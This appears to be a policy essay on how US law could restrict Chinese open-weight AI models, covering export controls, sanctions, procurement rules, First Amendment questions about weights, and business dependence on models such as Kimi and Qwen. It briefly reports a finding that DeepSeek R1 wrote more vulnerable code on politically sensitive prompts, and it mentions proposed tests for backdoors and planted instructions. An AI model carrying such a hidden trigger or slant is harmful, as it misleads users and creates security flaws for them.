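Prosecutors could use ordinary hacking law to charge an attacker who ran a downloaded DeepSeek model, but no American law would recover the file. Federal powers over technology mostly work by controlling transactions, such as shipments, payments or contracts, and someone who already has a copy of the weights can run them without any further transaction. Officials who want to restrict an open-weight model therefore have to look for something its users still need from somebody else.

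### Export controls and the Entity List

Export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and the 2018 statute behind them also applies abroad, as Cremean (2026) describes. But Commerce's regulations exclude published software and information, including files anyone can download from a public website. The AI Diffusion Rule kept that exclusion for published weights and controlled closed ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November formally removed the control on closed weights. Until then the text had stayed in the regulations unenforced, and officials could have revived it without notice, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

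Commerce wrote the exclusion for published material and can narrow it, as it has for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files that let a 3D printer make the core part of a gun. A similar exception for the weights of dangerous models would let officials require a licence before an American posted them. This would not help with Kimi K3, because Americans import it.

The Entity List restricts exports to the listed company, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes. It doesn't stop Americans from downloading that company's models, because a download sends the developer nothing. A source told Axios that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence, but Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still used its model after the July break-in.

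Listing creates some risk for users. An American firm could break the law by sending Z.ai controlled technical data when asking for help with a fault. Cautious lawyers may tell clients to avoid a listed company, which is perhaps what the Axios source meant by "effectively".

Closed models are much easier for US law to reach. The June letter to Anthropic treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export, and one Lawfare analysis found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for it. The theory is in some tension with Commerce's older guidance that selling computing capacity is not an export. No court ruled on the question, since Anthropic complied and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. The day after the recall, according to another Lawfare article, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and marketed it by promising borderless access.

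### Foreign technology rules and sanctions

Commerce can also prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. Just Security argues that the department could use this power to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese services, and cites two precedents. In 2024 Commerce banned a single company's product, Kaspersky's antivirus software, because Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it prohibited a whole category, Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars.

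The reasoning behind the Kaspersky order fits a Chinese chatbot app better than a downloaded model. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and constantly receives updates from its maker, whereas a file of weights receives no updates and sends no data back. Commerce would have to rely on faults already in the weights, for which there is some evidence. Just Security cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities. Even the Kaspersky order covered only sales and updates, and people who kept using their existing copies faced no penalty.

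The president can impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency, the president can freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Sanctions on Moonshot would stop payments for its hosted service and would probably stop cloud companies from signing the agreement that K3's licence requires.

However, the act does not let the president regulate imports of "information or informational materials", in any format. Congress wrote this exemption with publications, films and compact discs in mind, and nobody has tested whether a model's weights qualify. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on it when they blocked Trump's first orders against TikTok. Commerce's foreign technology programme rests on the same 1977 act, so a company fighting a ban on Chinese models under that programme could also raise the exemption.

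Running a downloaded file also may not count as dealing with its developer. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury could not sanction parts of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, that ran automatically and that nobody could alter or withdraw. The court held that nobody could own such code, so it was not property. Moonshot likewise cannot recall its published weights, but it attaches a licence to them and claims rights under it, which gives Treasury a better argument than it had against Tornado Cash.

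### Purchasing rules and duties on hosts

The government's power is strongest when it is the customer. It can refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models, and it can ask the same of its suppliers. Since 2020, the law against Huawei equipment has barred agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment in any part of their business, even in work unrelated to the government. If Congress copied that rule for AI, a firm with one small federal contract would have to stop using Kimi throughout its business or give up the contract.

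This power also has limits. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court blocked parts of these actions a month later, according to National Law Review.

Existing proposals for cloud companies mostly concern who rents the computers. The law firm Steptoe (2024) describes planned rules that would require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers train large models. The rules might expose a Chinese laboratory training on American servers, but they would not affect an American customer running K3 on the same servers.

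Just Security proposes standards for the models that hosts offer, with NIST publishing tests for backdoors, planted instructions and political slant. NIST cannot make its guidance binding, but agencies can write it into contracts, as they did with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government data. Standards are needed because hosts may not test the models they offer. Microsoft announced that it had tested DeepSeek R1 before hosting it, but its documentation now states that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

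### Whether weights are speech

Any law against publishing or downloading weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the government required licences to export strong encryption. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program or a paper explaining it. Bernstein sued and won. On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one, and the majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

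The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. But in 2000 another appeals court reached a similar view of encryption code in *Junger v. Daley*. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

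*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the best case against protecting weights. Programmers read source code, but even a skilled engineer cannot interpret the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Weights mainly control what a machine does. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who notes that handing someone a padlock is the best way to show how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. If an object counted as speech because it conveys information about itself, the First Amendment would protect nearly everything.

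The best argument for First Amendment protection starts from how people use models. A language model produces text, and TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive it. A Lawfare essay goes further and treats language models themselves as "pure speech", so the government would need a compelling reason to restrict them and would have to use the narrowest means. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban a video game just because nobody can read its machine code, and that a limit on weights that kept people from using a model might be unconstitutional for the same reason. He responds that most people use models through a service and do not need the weights. That is true of someone drafting emails, but not of a researcher who wants to study a model's internal workings or a user who wants answers that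 the developer's filters would block.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that a model's outputs are hard to see as one human speaking to another but that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional. This seems the safest reading of the old cases. A ban on all open weights would be vulnerable even if courts gave weights only modest protection. Courts could also treat weights as speech and still uphold a rule limited to models that can help build weapons, just as the order in *Corley* survived although the court treated code as speech.

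The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision in *TikTok v. Garland* matters mainly for rules that single out China. The Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. The justices held that China's ability to demand data on 170 million American users was sufficient reason for the law, and that Chinese control of the company justified treating TikTok differently from other apps. They stressed that the ruling was narrow.

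Supporters of restrictions can cite the Supreme Court's TikTok decision as a sign that courts will defer to Congress on threats from China and accept a law that names a foreign adversary's company. The decision would strongly support a ban on DeepSeek's app. It offers less support for a ban on DeepSeek's weights, because a model on an American server sends no data to China. The government would have to argue that the weights have security flaws, which is possible but needs evidence, or that they spread propaganda. The Court chose not to rely on the government's fear that China would manipulate what TikTok users saw. In 1965 it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and a ban that cited Kimi's answers about Taiwan would invite comparison with that law.

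### A firm that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers

The Atlantic Council asked how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on local servers. A hypothetical example is an Ohio insurer that downloaded K3 in August 2026 and uses it to summarise claims.

| Instrument | Does it reach the insurer? | Cost of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No, since the insurer sends nothing abroad | None |
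| Entity List | Only if Moonshot were listed and the insurer sent it controlled items or data | Low for shipments, higher for emails |
| Foreign technology rules | Only if Commerce prohibited use as well as sale | Very high, because inspectors would need access to private servers |
| Sanctions | They would stop payments to Moonshot, but might not cover use of the file | Low for payments, very high for use |
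| Federal purchasing rules | Yes, if the insurer has federal contracts and the rules cover its own use | Low, because the insurer must certify its compliance |
| Duties on cloud hosts | No, since it has no host | None |

As of early December 2026, no federal measure stopped the insurer from doing this. If Congress banned use, the main obstacle to enforcement would be identifying violators. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record each model's source, version, licence and file hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Hashes identify exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so an inspector with a list of banned hashes would miss any version the insurer had fine-tuned.

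Inspectors would therefore depend on honest records or on an employee who reported the firm. Purchasing rules work better because a contractor must make a statement to the government, and one that knowingly lies to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. The rules cost little to enforce on firms that value their federal business, but they do not affect firms that have none.

### Where control can still work

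Khawam argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest one, since a laboratory needs thousands of them for its next model. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Commerce had admitted in 2023 that its chip rules did not cover rented computing, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.

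The rule has a legal weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, which suggests it doubted its existing authority. Enforcement has also been patchy. In June, FDD (2026) criticised Commerce guidance that let companies keep running chips they had bought without a licence.

Commerce has also tried to restrict the transfer of weights through conditions on chip exports. In January 2026 it began requiring nine certifications for exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China, one of which commits cloud companies not to transfer model weights trained on those chips. If publishing counts as a transfer, this commitment could in theory keep a Chinese model closed, but Commerce would have trouble proving which chips produced which model.

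An American company can disrupt distillation before the copied model is released, because the laboratory copying its model has to send it millions of requests, and the company can spot the accounts and close them. Once the copy is public, officials can punish the laboratory, but people who downloaded the copy can keep it.

After a model's weights are published, the government can still act through the large companies that host it, and this leverage grows as models get larger. Most American users of a model as large as K3 rely on a modest number of cloud companies, which the government can easily find. Pressing these companies too hard would be counterproductive, as Dean Ball of OpenAI warned in a post quoted by The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. If the big cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models, he wrote, start-ups would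 turn to "sketchier providers". The government also has less leverage over smaller models, which anyone with a good desktop computer can run.

Criminals are the hardest users for US law to reach. They have no federal contracts, need no agreement with Moonshot and can rent servers abroad. The available powers can keep Chinese models out of government systems and make them less convenient for large companies, which is most of what China hawks want, but they do little about the misuse of published weights that worries Amodei.

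### An American developer before publication

US law has far more reach over an American company that has trained a model but not yet published its weights. Officials know where to find the company, and that one developer holds every authorised copy. Frontier training costs so much that officials would need to watch only a few companies. If they delayed or refused a release, the decision would take effect at once, as Anthropic's recall did.

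Officials can easily reach a developer before it publishes a model's weights, but they have little legal authority to act. No federal statute requires a developer to test a model before publishing it or lets an agency stop the release. Biden's order required developers only to provide information, and Trump's framework is voluntary. Officials could send another letter like the one to Anthropic, but a developer could answer that the export regulations exclude published material. Commerce could remove that defence by writing an exception like the one for gun files, but it would then probably face a lawsuit.

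Bernstein's case is closer to this situation than to the insurer's, because he too needed permission to publish. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before speech. In 1965, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about Maryland's film censorship that the censor must bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and give the film's owner a prompt route to a judge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. Including them is sensible because the statute could then survive whether or not courts treat weights as speech.

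A careful statute would regulate models based on what they can do, such as writing working exploits, and not on the opinions they express. It would set a deadline for the agency's review and, during that review, let the developer publish its research and source code and offer the model as a service. OpenAI's plan lets a developer release its model if the testers run late, which protects speech but could allow the irreversible release of a dangerous model because an underfunded office fell behind. Having the agency ask a court for a short extension would be safer.

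Such a statute would still cover only companies within American jurisdiction, and it would work only until someone leaked a model's weights, as happened with the first LLaMA. It also wouldn't affect Chinese models that are already public. According to a Just Security essay against blanket bans, export controls on open models would likely be porous, and officials should choose how each model is released based on its risks.

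## Whether open weights spread power or create dependence

American law does little to stop a company from running a Chinese model it has downloaded, so the company has to judge the risk itself. The industry letter of July 2026 says open weights will free it from dependence on a few suppliers. The chairmen of the two House committees warn that cheap Chinese weights are a way to make it dependent. Both claims could be true, since a company can keep its copy of a model and still need someone else to build the next one.

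One way to test whether open weights create dependence is to compare how long a model would keep working if its developer cut off supply with how long a company using it would need to find a replacement. The company is vulnerable if the model would stop working first.

### How much Americans use Chinese models

The most quoted figure, from the marketplace OpenRouter, is that 60 per cent of the tokens requested from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren 2026).

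That number may not reflect the whole economy. The House committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs weights on its own machines leaves no billing record. But the number could also be too high, because people who use OpenRouter tend to like comparing and swapping models, and OpenRouter doesn't count the requests that many large firms send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

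Token share is also a poor guide to spending. If closed models cost four times as much per token as open ones, open models with 60 per cent of the tokens would receive about 27 per cent of the money. If closed models cost 30 times as much, their share would fall to about 5 per cent.

Other measures have similar problems. The download figures that put the Chinese share at 41 per cent count an engineer's brief experiment the same as a bank's permanent installation. Luong relays a rough estimate by a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. That is hard to reconcile with the survey cited by the Little Tech founders, in which almost half of the companies ran most of their live products on open-weight models from any country. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026)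 puts the Chinese share of the world's AI workloads at 1 per cent in late 2024 and 30 per cent a year later. Use of Chinese models is clearly growing, but none of these figures shows how much American business would suffer if the supply stopped.

### What explains the price gap

Price gaps as large as the committees' figure of up to 30 times usually involve models of different quality. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 34 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4, but V4 was well behind the frontier. The gap is smaller when quality is similar. Luong compared Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2 in January 2026, when both scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Counting input and output together, Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

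Subsidies explain some of the low prices in China, where three provincial-level governments have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. But they can't directly explain why a Chinese model is cheap on an American server. Competition among American hosts, as the Manhattan Institute points out, pushes the price towards the cost of computing, and the hosts don't have to recover what Alibaba or DeepSeek spent on training. American customers therefore get the training free, but only while someone in China keeps funding it.

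These prices are for paid services. A company with its own servers pays for the chips even when they sit idle, so running a large model privately is probably cheap only for firms that use it heavily and steadily.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House inquiry offers better evidence of dependence than the market figures, because the committees asked companies which models they run. In April they wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere requesting their communications with Chinese model providers, according to Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

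Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on an American provider's servers. Each day, one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Both would keep working if Alibaba stopped publishing models, but to replace the models, Airbnb would have to fine-tune another one and check that customers got equally good answers. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, does not estimate how long that would take.

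DoorDash told the committees that it had 25 families of Chinese models in real use, meaning each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, so the count shows how freely its engineers choose Chinese models rather than how much the company relies on them. Replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash said most other uses could switch to another model almost immediately.

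Anysphere's case is different because the Chinese model is part of its main product. Composer 2, the coding model in Cursor, was built on Kimi K2.5, which the public learned only after an outside developer identified the base model. According to Constantin, the company has no timetable for its plan to explore phasing out Chinese models. Besides the geopolitical risk it cited to the committees, Anysphere has a commercial reason to switch. SpaceX, which bought the company in August, develops the Grok models, and Cursor has helped train them, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

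Companies that build on open-weight models are safer from a sudden cut-off than customers of closed models. DoorDash might need six months to replace an embedded model, but the old one would keep running in the meantime. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 one evening in June and waited 18 days to get it back.

The harder problem is that the companies have no American open-weight model to switch to that matches the best Chinese ones. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. A company unhappy with Moonshot can move to Alibaba or DeepSeek. If all the Chinese laboratories stopped publishing at once, it would eventually have to pay for a closed American model or accept a weaker open one. So American users depend little on any single Chinese developer and much more on the Chinese government's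 willingness to let developers publish.

### Who gains when models are cheap

Companies that sell or rent computing power gain when models are cheap, while closed developers have to justify their prices to customers who could download a model nearly as good. Axios warned in its report on the July letter that plentiful open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic.

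| Company | What it sells | Likely effect of cheap open models | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | More demand | Signed at launch |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Rented computing and access to many models | More demand for servers | Both signed |
| Palantir | Software for companies and governments | Lower costs, more choice of supplier | Signed at launch |
| Google | Closed models, rented computing | Pressure on model prices, more demand for servers | Signed within days |
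| OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Pressure on prices | Signed within days |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Pressure on prices | Did not sign |

On 1 July Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that charging companies by the token had "gone completely wrong", and Palantir announced that it would build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for federal agencies. In August he said the frontier laboratories were "trying to drug addict us to a future they believe they control", according to AI Central. In November the House Select Committee on China, announcing its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Karp and the committee both complain of suppliers that win customers first and exploit them later. Palantir's customers would still depend on Palantir, though, unless they were free to run the custom models without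 it.

Restrictions on open models would not clearly enrich the closed laboratories either. Axios suggested that such restrictions could raise the cost of AI and slow its adoption, which would hurt the laboratories' margins. This argument is weaker for a rule aimed only at Chinese models, because closed American models are the obvious replacement for much of the work.

### Self-interest and sincere concern

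David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to suppress its competitors. A company may profit from a policy it sincerely favours, and its financial interest doesn't make its claims false. To judge the accusation, it would help to know whether the company supports measures that cost it money, whether it keeps its view when its commercial position changes, and whether its proposals would still make sense if a competitor had written them.

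Anthropic's stance on distillation protects its revenue, and AI Central observes that chip controls would also protect its investment in training. But mandatory testing would delay its releases as well as other companies', and Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the general public. Its opposition to a ban on Chinese models may have required little sacrifice, because Amodei published that view only after the industry had rallied against a ban and while critics were accusing Anthropic of wanting one.

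The companies on the other side have no better record. Nothing in the July letter would have reduced Nvidia's sales. Meta's safety reasons for keeping a model closed may have been real, but its policy changes also followed its commercial needs. OpenAI signed the letter while reportedly seeking limits on Chinese models. The start-ups at least stated their interest plainly when they told the White House they couldn't afford the alternative.

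The Manhattan Institute proposes that Congress exempt closed laboratories from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A laboratory that refused to publish a model that had passed its evaluation would need a reason other than the model's danger. The institute says laboratories keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear distillation, which is mainly a commercial concern when better Chinese models are already free to download.

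This evidence matters most where outsiders cannot check a company's claims. Anyone can compare prices or repeat a hacking test, but Amodei's claims about biological weapons rest partly on what Anthropic sees in its own models and usage records. Independent testers would let officials judge those claims without judging his motives.

### What Chinese developers and Beijing can withdraw

Moonshot cannot take back Kimi K2.5 from companies that have downloaded it, but it can set stricter terms for later models, as it did with the resale clause in K3's licence. The committees see such clauses as part of a plan to make users dependent and then charge them. Ordinary business pressure may also explain the clauses, since Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds it uncertain whether Chinese developers' ways of making money from open weights will last. Alibaba and Z.ai, however, have continued to publish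 some models under free licences.

The Chinese government could have a larger effect. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 items to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Recent additions had mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 items concern AI and that the public had until 15 November to comment.

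Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or unpublished core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. No Chinese model released by 20 October had come close, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models did, one of which was Kimi K3.
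- It ranks among the world's ten best on public evaluations, by any of several measures that include safety and how often people use it.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it does not affect K3's weights. But the exemption is narrower than the one Biden's officials wrote in 2025, which let American developers publish new weights of any size. A Chinese laboratory might need a licence before publishing a new model above these thresholds. The draft is unclear on this, but ChinaTalk notes that a registration form issued with it includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

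ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, during the consultation. This shows that the draft had not stopped releases, though it does not prove that Moonshot was hurrying. Laboratories could also keep a model just under two trillion parameters, though it might still need a licence if it ranked in the top ten.

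The controls would not cover services that foreigners reach through websites, apps or paid APIs. If Beijing adopted the draft and then refused licences for the best models, Americans could still use them on the Chinese companies' servers but could not download them. Users would lose the ability to run those models without sending data to the developer or risking being cut off. An American company that moved to the developer's servers to keep using a Chinese model would be far more dependent than Airbnb is now.

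If a developer stopped publishing new weights, the harm to companies using its models would depend on what they use them for. Airbnb probably doesn't need the newest model to summarize support calls, so its present copy could serve for years. Cursor sells coding help to programmers who can compare it with the latest closed models, so it would probably lose customers within months if its base model stopped improving. Security could also worsen, because attackers can study a public model for as long as they like, and if they found a reliable way to trick it, users could no longer count on the developer for a better version.

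### How adoption feeds Chinese industry

Beijing also has reasons to want Chinese companies to keep releasing open weights. Luong, writing for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes two ways in which adoption strengthens Chinese AI. First, companies can improve on each other's models. DeepSeek built a version of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen, and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, adapted another Qwen model into a video-captioning tool that became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Second, popular open releases help new companies attract staff and investors. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong.

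The other is through factory data. Open models make AI cheap enough for manufacturers to use widely, and their machines then produce records that developers can use to improve the models. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where using AI and high-definition cameras to inspect products cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than $140,000 a year. Small models are enough for such work, so American controls on advanced chips do little to slow it.

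American customers contribute little to either process directly. Airbnb's private copies of Qwen return no data to Alibaba, and Cursor sells its version of Kimi instead of publishing it. Developers who post their adapted models online help Chinese laboratories along with everyone else. Americans mainly contribute by adding to the models' reputation and to the number of tools other people build around them.

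Luong also lists obstacles, including strict Chinese privacy law and data that one Chinese AI founder called "fragmented and scattered". Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that China has a data advantage. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and the leading models now improve mainly through specialised training that raw data does not provide. This is a strong objection to the idea that China's data will put it ahead of the American frontier, but a weaker one to Luong's claim about factories, where a small model that recognises faulty parts can be valuable without being near the frontier.

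Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance these gains against its wish for control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source", but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the October draft as a sign that Beijing wants others to know it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now.

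Carrying out that threat would give Beijing less leverage than it has with rare earths. Factories use up their magnets and have to buy more, but American companies could keep using the Chinese models they already had while they looked for replacements. Amazon, Nvidia and other American publishers of open weights would also face much less competition for those companies' business.
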